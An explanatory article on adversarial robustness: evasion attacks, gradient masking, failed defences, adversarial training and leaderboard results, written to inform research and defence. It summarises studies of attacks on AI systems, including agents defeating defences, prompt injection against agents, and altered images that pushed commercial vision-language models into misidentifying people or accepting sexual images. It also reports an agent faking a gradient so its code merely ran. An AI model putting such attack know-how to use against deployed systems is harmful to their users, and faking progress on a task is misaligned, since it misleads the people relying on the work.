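# Adversarial robustness as an unsolved problem, and how practitioners learn that it is

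## What is adversarial robustness, and what would count as solving it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, engineers collect thousands of emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting model then sorts new mail. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on examples they held back from training, on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. Spammers have good reason to break that assumption, and they learned early to misspell telltale words and pad their messages with words common in ordinary mail.

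An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs on such inputs. The problem remains open even in its simplest laboratory form. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised for a 2026 conference) describes a decade of slow progress on what it calls "toy" versions of the problem.

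### The first demonstrations

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) describes an attack on classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in each file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. The attack used the gradient to find and make the additions that would lower the classifier's maliciousness score fastest. Against a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file through. The same method altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7", though the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

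Neural networks, models built from many units of simple arithmetic, at first looked much harder to evade. For many files, small changes barely affected the network's score, so the attack had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that steered the altered files towards typical harmless ones, and it worked on neural networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's label, and for every image and network they tried, they found one that a person could hardly see. An image-recognition network labelled a whole set of their altered photographs "ostrich". A classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise had made them almost unreadable, but changes about a sixteenth as large,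 found by search, reduced accuracy to zero.

The changes also carried over between models. Among six digit classifiers, a second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images altered to defeat the first, depending on the pair. Some altered images caused errors in networks trained on entirely different data. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process. *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 survey, likewise places evasion at test time and poisoning at training time. Model extraction means copying a model without its owner's consent, and data leakage means recovering private information about the records a model was trained on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),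 the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers all four. Adversarial robustness usually means robustness to evasion, which is the main subject here.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which defines the attacks the claim covers by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

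Some attackers may accept any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a classifier to label a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error.

A threat model usually sets a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For images, researchers commonly limit how far any single pixel value may move. A standard budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the model's answer should not change either. Other fields need other limits. A spammer can replace only so many words before the message stops serving its purpose, while a malware author may change a program a great deal as long as it still works as intended.

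An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the model's internal numbers and know its defences, to black-box access, where they can at most send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper, adds a grey-box level between them and a "no-box" level with no direct access. White-box tests are the norm in research because they permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. They also follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

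Keeping the classifier's details secret gave little protection in the PDF experiments. Biggio and colleagues gave one simulated attacker only 100 sample files and the target classifier's labels for them. The attacker trained a stand-in model on these, attacked that model, and evaded the real classifier almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge did.

Real attackers seldom fit these categories neatly. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) raises the concern that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and abilities as either present or absent. Results from different threat models also should not be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, illustrates this with two success rates that measure different risks. One is for a hidden trigger that produces an action the attacker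 chose, and the other is for a printed patch that only makes a task fail.

### Robustness as a worst case

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average error on its examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as the same search with an attacker inside it:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

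Here x is an input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and y is its correct label. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with y and large when it does not. δ (delta) is the attacker's change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, which uses the change within the budget that makes the loss largest. The minimum outside represents training, which adjusts the parameters to keep even this worst loss low. Adversarial training applies the formula by generating adversarial examples during training and adjusting the model to label them correctly.

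The formula is attractive because, if the loss stays small enough at the worst allowed change, no allowed attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A linear model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, shows why the worst case can be so far from the typical one. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.02, and lowering every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, increases the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per input, or 1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0 in total. An attacker can turn a "yes" into a "no" by reversing the direction of every change, which lowers a score of 1.5 to −0.5.

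If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √1,000 × 0.002, or about 0.06. The gap widens with the number of inputs, since the worst-case shift grows in proportion to that number and the random shift only with its square root. At 100,000 inputs, the worst-case shift is 200 and the typical random shift is about 0.6.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this arithmetic is the main cause of the problem, because neural networks behave much more like linear models than their complexity suggests. Their experiments support the distinction between random and worst-case changes. A digit classifier with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and training on random noise with the same maximum size as the adversarial changes left the error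 rate between 86% and 90%.

Linearity may not be the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network labels with high confidence as, say, a cat. For small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that set extended in roughly 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 20 or fewer for real photographs of one class. A set that fills so much of the space lies close to almost any photograph, so a small change can reach it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but this correlation does not establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

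### Measuring the worst case

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 budget.

Evaluators usually can't compute the worst change exactly for large networks, so they run particular attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. In the teaching study *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran two white-box attacks on the same small classifier of digit images, whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. One attack took a single step in the direction that raised the loss, while the other took 20 smaller steps and adjusted its direction along the way.

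| Accuracy under | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 98.63% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 1.72% |
| 20-step attack | 98.63% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 0.41% |

At a budget of 0.15, the same model looks nearly twice as robust under the weaker attack. Even 32.47% is only an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it further. Mądry and colleagues restarted their 2017 attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images to see how much it was missing. The attack reached very similar losses each time, which was reassuring, but they acknowledged that this did not rule out rare, much worse points that the search had missed.

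Tests that don't search for a successful attack reveal even less about worst-case robustness. Hummel and colleagues also applied preset misspellings, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase to spam messages, and the spam classifier they tested let none of them through. Nobody had chosen those changes to defeat the classifier, so the result does not measure its worst case. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system fails one time in a billion and a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

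### What "solved" can mean

In the strictest sense, solving adversarial robustness means building a model that keeps its correct outputs under every allowed change to the input. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot do. Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after more than a decade of work, present networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision. Robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255 would not solve the whole problem, since real attackers need not keep to such small changes. Carlini and colleagues still defend work on this narrow problem, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

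A more practical standard is a guarantee that holds for a realistic threat model and leaves the system usable. A certified defence provides a guarantee through a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Such proofs are hard to get for realistic threats because they need a precise description of what the attacker may do, and "any edit that leaves the malware working" is much harder to describe precisely than "no pixel moves by more than 8/255". The problem is harder still for language models. Rando and colleagues see little hope of defences with a principled foundation there, because researchers almost always let attackers use any text and "harmful output" has no formal definition. The same difficulty applies to prompt injection, in which text placed in material a language model reads is followed by the model as an instruction. The system must also stay usable,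 which rules out a filter that stops every attack by rejecting half of all legitimate files.

The loosest standard is that the whole system be secure enough for its use. A model that errs under attack may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not as the only barrier against malware. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because it depends so heavily on the application. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also considers the whole system. It notes that security engineers already work with subtle bugs and code too large to understand fully, and that some of their practices carry over to machine learning. One obstacle it describes is that a defender often cannot tell whether a model is under attack or just receiving unfamiliar input. A system can stop being secure enough without any change to the model, for instance when its owner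 connects it to more valuable data.

People who disagree about progress are often applying different standards. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". They meant secure against a precise class of attacks, in which the attacker follows gradients to make small changes to each pixel, and their networks had improved greatly against these. The same results failed the strict standard, because their best network for small colour photographs still mislabelled more than half of its test images under attack.

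The standard people choose also depends on what they want robustness for. A scientist who uses adversarial examples to compare machine and human vision has reason to care about any gap, even one that no criminal would exploit. A security engineer may care much less about a gap that attackers have no reason to exploit. Carlini and colleagues remark, for example, that there may be little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. They also hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not refute the defence, though such an attack may still harm a company that relies on the defence.

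Clearer definitions would settle some, but not all, of these disputes. Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences failed soon after publication against the attacks they were claimed to withstand.

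## Why have so many proposed defences failed when tested again?

Most of these defences had weaknesses from the start that their designers' own tests missed. The attacks the designers tried mostly failed, so the published robust accuracy was high. When other researchers attacked the same models with better-suited methods, much of the robustness disappeared. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

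### Why tests overstate robustness

Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on inputs where the first one failed. Running several attacks can tighten the bound.

If a model normally classifies 100 inputs correctly and one attack breaks 20 of them, at most 80 are robust. Suppose a second attack breaks 35, including 10 that the first had already broken. Together the attacks have broken 20 + 35 − 10 = 45 different inputs, so at most 55 are robust. A third attack might lower that number or leave it at 55, but it can't raise it.

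A tester who reported only the stronger attack's result would give a figure of 65, which is ten too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore recommend running many attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image.

The bound holds only if the attack stays within the perturbation budget and the tester runs the defence as its designers intended. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some of the defences they collected, so breaking one of those does not definitively refute it. A defence that uses randomness may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so testers need another rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Athalye and colleagues checked that their attacks on two such defences still worked when success required ten wrong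 answers in ten runs.

### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers change the image in repeated small steps guided by the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient is not useful to the attack, even though changes within the allowed size can still cause a misclassification.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the image. Values of 0.62 and 0.621 both become 0.6, so raising a pixel from one to the other doesn't change the classifier's output, and the gradient for that pixel is zero. The same is true of nearly every other pixel, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the image unchanged.

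Rounding pixel values to the nearest tenth makes a harmful change harder to find, but it can also make that change larger. A pixel at 0.62 rounds to 0.6. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can raise it to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget.

Athalye and colleagues got around steps like this by leaving the defence in place when the model classified the image, but replacing the step with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply return its input unchanged, since rounding changes the input only slightly. The resulting gradient directions are slightly wrong, but they are good enough over many updates to the image.

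Randomness can mask gradients too. If a defence resizes each image at random, a gradient computed from one resizing may point in a poor direction for the next, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random choices. Other defences clean the image through a long series of computations, and the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through them. Researchers can again replace these computations with an approximation.

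Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack | Many small, corrected steps should do at least as well as one large step |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
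| Some inputs survive when the budget is unlimited | An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A directed search should do better than chance |
| A much larger budget does not increase the success rate | Every change that the smaller budget allowed is still available |

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a clear case when they studied image compression as a defence. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. One compressor they tested, Hyperprior, is a neural network designed to store images efficiently, so any masking was accidental. A classifier correctly labelled 78.73% of unaltered photographs after Hyperprior had compressed them. The table shows the accuracy of the same setup under three attacks with a budget of 4/255.

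| Attack on the classifier with Hyperprior | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| White-box, using Hyperprior's own gradients | 78.84% |
| Black-box, ignoring Hyperprior | 48.76% |
| Adaptive, using gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior | 0.98% |

The second row shows that an attacker who ignored the defence did far better than one who used its gradients, a warning that the defence may not be as perfect as the first row alone suggests. The researchers also replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. In a 400-step attack at a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 77.84% with the real gradients and 76.58% with the random ones, so the real gradients gave the attack no advantage.

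### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector has an easier job than a robust classifier, because it only has to recognise that something is wrong with an input and reject it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Its attacks defeated feature squeezing, a combined detection scheme that simplifies an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. They also defeated a group of other detectors working together. The combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than their individual parts.

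Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues then attacked each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

The table compares some of the designers' results with those of the new attacks. The rows can't be compared with each other because the datasets and the ways of measuring the budget differ.

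| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

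The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the nearest match an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues argue that even this defence fails in principle, because they found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice the search for the nearest match is imperfect, which hindered their best attack.

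Some designers had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. The team behind random resizing called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend's designers thought that attacking the whole system would be too difficult and take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

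The designers of thermometer encoding built an attack specifically for their defence and trained the model against it. But the attack was weak, so training against it gave little protection from a better one, and their model ended up less robust than one with ordinary adversarial training. Their own results had already suggested the attack was weak, since it reduced accuracy only to 80% despite being a white-box attack, while adversarial images prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%.

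Two of the nine defences held up, and both used forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. The other kept 15% at about half that budget, compared with over 70% for the Mądry version. The designers of this second defence had reported a similarly low figure because they had tested it with a strong attack.

By 2020 most authors knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' authors had tried to test them this way. Some strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

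The ten methods tested in 2017 and the thirteen defences tested in 2020 do not give a failure rate for the field, because the number of comparable defences that would have survived is unknown. The 2018 study is better evidence because it covered every accepted paper that met its conditions, although it was limited to one conference in one year.

### Checklists, standard attacks and adaptive tests

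Researchers responded with rules for testing. Athalye and colleagues asked authors to state an exact claim, such as a percentage of correct answers within a given budget against an attacker with full access, and to release their code and trained model. Only four of the nine defences in their study had complete source code available at the time. Athalye and colleagues also wanted the final adaptive attack to come after all changes to the defence, because adjusting a defence until a particular attack fails reveals little about how it will perform against the next one.

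The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* put such advice into a checklist. Checklists catch careless mistakes, but researchers can rely on them instead of attacking the defence properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to conclude that a defence without the five warning signs was not masking its gradients. But some defences that inject random noise mask their gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

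AutoAttack, a widely used package, runs a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks on any image classifier. When its developers used it to repeat published evaluations, they found lower robustness than reported in almost all of them. It also makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. The black-box attacks help against gradient masking because they don't need gradients.

AutoAttack is a fixed package of attacks, so it isn't tailored to each new defence, and designers may end up building defences that withstand its attacks but not others. The main public leaderboard that uses it excludes some designs that only obstruct gradients, and its organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that lower a model's score.

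Adaptive testing is the strongest of these remedies and the hardest to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it cannot be automated, because the attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence. A poor result may therefore reflect the tester's skill as much as the defence. Researchers testing their own defences also have a conflict of interest, since a successful attack may leave them with nothing to publish.

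Another shortcut is to reuse the attack that broke an earlier version. Räber and colleagues describe an example from diffusion purification, in which an image generator removes suspected changes from an input. After an attack defeated one such defence, the same researchers proposed an improved version and tested it only with that attack. In a small test, Räber and colleagues reduced the new version's accuracy to about 20% at a budget of 8/255. Testing it more thoroughly is slow, because the defence needs over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card.

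### Vision defences re-tested since 2024

Newer defences have continued to fail when tested again. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence inspired by the human eye that combines information from an image at several scales. Another group published a re-evaluation in February 2025, and Räber and colleagues cite this re-evaluation among cases where defences failed once attackers got around masked gradients.

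Räber and colleagues' own results on compression are more mixed. Some compressors replace the detail they discard with invented but plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree. The researchers found that these realistic compressors were consistently harder to attack. They argue that realism gives genuine protection, because the rebuilt image still looks like the photographs the classifier was trained on and the invented texture covers the attacker's changes.

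The protection shrinks under longer attacks. Most of the experiments used 10-step attacks. With a compressor called CRDR at its most realistic setting, accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 19.22% after 400. At the less realistic setting, it fell from 16.24% to 7.68%, so the more realistic setting was still more accurate under the longer attack, though both accuracies were low.

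Räber and colleagues conclude that masking does not explain the advantage. Their plots of how the loss varies around an image show some masking in both settings, but no more in the realistic one. They also placed CRDR in front of 11 top-ranked robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and it made all of them less accurate. A reasonable reading is that realism makes an otherwise unprotected classifier harder to attack, though better attacks may reduce this advantage further.

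Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-tested 11 defences against adversarial patches. A patch is a visible area that the attacker may change without limit, such as a printed picture held in front of the body. The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, most of them meant to stop a detector from finding a person, and applied them to produce 94,000 images.

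Average precision measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well a detector finds people without raising false alarms. Without a defence, the detectors' average score was 30.74. NutNet, the best of the nine defences in the main comparison, raised it to 76.53, but its worst result for any combination of patch and detector was 55.79. Another defence, Zmask, averaged 56.71, with a worst result of 6.43. An attacker who can choose the patch will care much more about the worst result than the average.

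Those patches targeted only the detectors. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks that also targeted the defences, many of the defences failed. SAC, which tries to locate the patch and cover it, was easy to bypass. Three others resisted the attacks better.

PAD was almost unaffected, which the researchers attribute to a large component model whose gradients are difficult to optimise. This is a weak reason for confidence, because gradient masking produces the same difficulty and a later attack may get around it. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image and did less well with printed patches, partly because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

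The explanation for Zmask and another defence, Jedi, is more encouraging. Both look for properties that effective patches tend to have, such as unusually strong activity inside the detector. An attacker who suppresses those properties to avoid detection also weakens the patch, and better gradients would not remove that trade-off. However, Zmask's worst result shows that it still fails badly against some ordinary patches.

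Tests of privacy defences have gone wrong in the same way. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a model trained on photographs of people. Researchers had usually tested defences with one fixed attack at its published settings. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger.

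On a standard set of celebrity faces, the measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and some of the largest increases were for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. For one of these, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

The choice of test also affects results for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed tests overstated how well several defences worked against prompt injection, though some defences that act on the whole system still gave protection under adaptive attack.

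### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

If too few experts have time to test defences, automating the work would help. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can do it. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images, within a set limit, so that the defended model mislabels them. It succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

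Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences to include. They identified 211 suitably varied ones with public code but could get only 46 running, mostly because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. These 46 papers gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course. Because old code is so hard to run, many published defences may never have had an independent test.

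In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the 51 research implementations defeated 11 of them, or 21%. It used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked through four stages, with fewer defences surviving to each:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients from it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
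| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agents had trouble with old software and with masked gradients. None defeated any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the best agent never found the right correction. In one case it invented a gradient by adding up the pixel values, which let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. Giving an agent a published paper that had already broken the defence did not help much.

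The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, reports higher scores. Several agents together defeated 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the course versions. Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 30% and 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the course versions, at 75%, but defeated only 13% of the research implementations, so success on course versions is a poor guide to success on real code.

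These scores come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that improved on more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, although they did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. This weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but does not overturn it, since the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* still failed to break most of the research defences. Their failure is only weak evidence that those defences work, because a different attack might succeed, and in many cases the agent had not managed to run the model.

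Attacks on widely used systems may not need such ingenuity. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to create altered images using publicly available models. They showed these images to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

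## How much robustness do the surviving defences deliver?

Adversarial training has held up best when other researchers re-tested it. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that holds against every attack up to a stated size. Both give real protection, but not much by the standards of ordinary security. The best adversarially trained network for small colour photographs still misclassifies about a quarter of its test images under attack. For a larger photograph, a certificate may cover a change of less than half a brightness level out of 255 at each pixel if the attacker spreads the change over the whole image.

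### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training puts the formula by Mądry and colleagues into practice by alternating between attacking the network and adjusting its parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual procedure for a budget of 8/255:

1. Take a batch of training images and make a small random change to each one, within the budget.
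2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with the next batch.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attack may move it anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 123. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which step 4 reduces to 128. The attack has to start again for every batch because the network has changed since the last one.

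Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss called TRADES in the last step. TRADES adds the network's error on the original image to a penalty for any difference between its outputs on the original and altered images. Giving the penalty more weight favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

The method depends on the quality of the attack inside it, as the failure of thermometer encoding showed.

### What it costs

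With the ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation. Robust networks also need far more data. CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million additional images from an image generator. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

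Adversarial training can also reduce a network's accuracy on unaltered inputs, known as clean accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists results for ResNet-50, a common network design, on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With ordinary training, the network has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of zero. An adversarially trained version reaches a robust accuracy of 34.96% at a budget of 4/255, but its clean accuracy is 64.02%.

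Robustness to an attacker's small changes does not guarantee robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The network with ordinary training classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, and several adversarially trained networks do better than the ordinary one across a wider set of distortions that includes noise and blur.

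### The best scores on record

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network in each category of RobustBench's model collection. The newest entries in the collection date from 2024. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still used the leading CIFAR-10 network as the most robust of their 18 networks.

| Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
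|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value (L∞) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (L2) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, similar images in 100 classes | 8/255 for each value (L∞) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 for each value (L∞) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The symbols in brackets are norms, which measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, or a much larger change to a few of them.

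The ImageNet network loses about a quarter of its correct answers under attack, even though the perturbation budget is half the one used for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the loss is more than two fifths.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The first two rows of the next table come from the late-2020 edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Network, at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
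|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method from 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by about 8 in the next four. The 2020 edition listed four published defences with robust accuracy below 2%.

Claims of small gains near the top of the leaderboard need as much caution as claims about any other defence. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to already trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal values. In the paper's own tests on a small network, the addition raised accuracy from 51.56% to as much as 55.26%, even under an attack designed to defeat it. But RobustBench now ranks networks with the addition slightly below plain networks of the same design. One pair scores 68.94% with it and 71.07%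 without, which suggests that better attacks have removed the gain.

Speech recognition is harder to protect because the model has to get a long sequence of words right. Many organisations take a public speech model, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (*TransferBreaker*, 2026) used only the public model to make barely audible changes to recordings, then tested the private models on them. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken, rose from 16.4 to 92.6. Standard adversarial training lowered the error rate, but not enough for practical use.

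Nafez and colleagues' own method brought the rate down to 27.8. Much of the improvement came from a narrower threat model, in which the attacker could examine only the public model, so they trained on attacks against that model. Training on these attacks alone gave limited protection against an attacker who knew the method and used it to build a similar private model. They then added training against a mixture of attacks on both models, which improved protection against this attacker but weakened it somewhat against the simpler one.

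### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out by training networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For perfect generated images, one version of it is:

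> L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. The researchers estimated this remaining loss at 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the better generators they had.

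According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computing power, reached 71.59%, while the older network, with 267 million, reached 70.69%. With more computing power, the researchers set the record of 73.71%.

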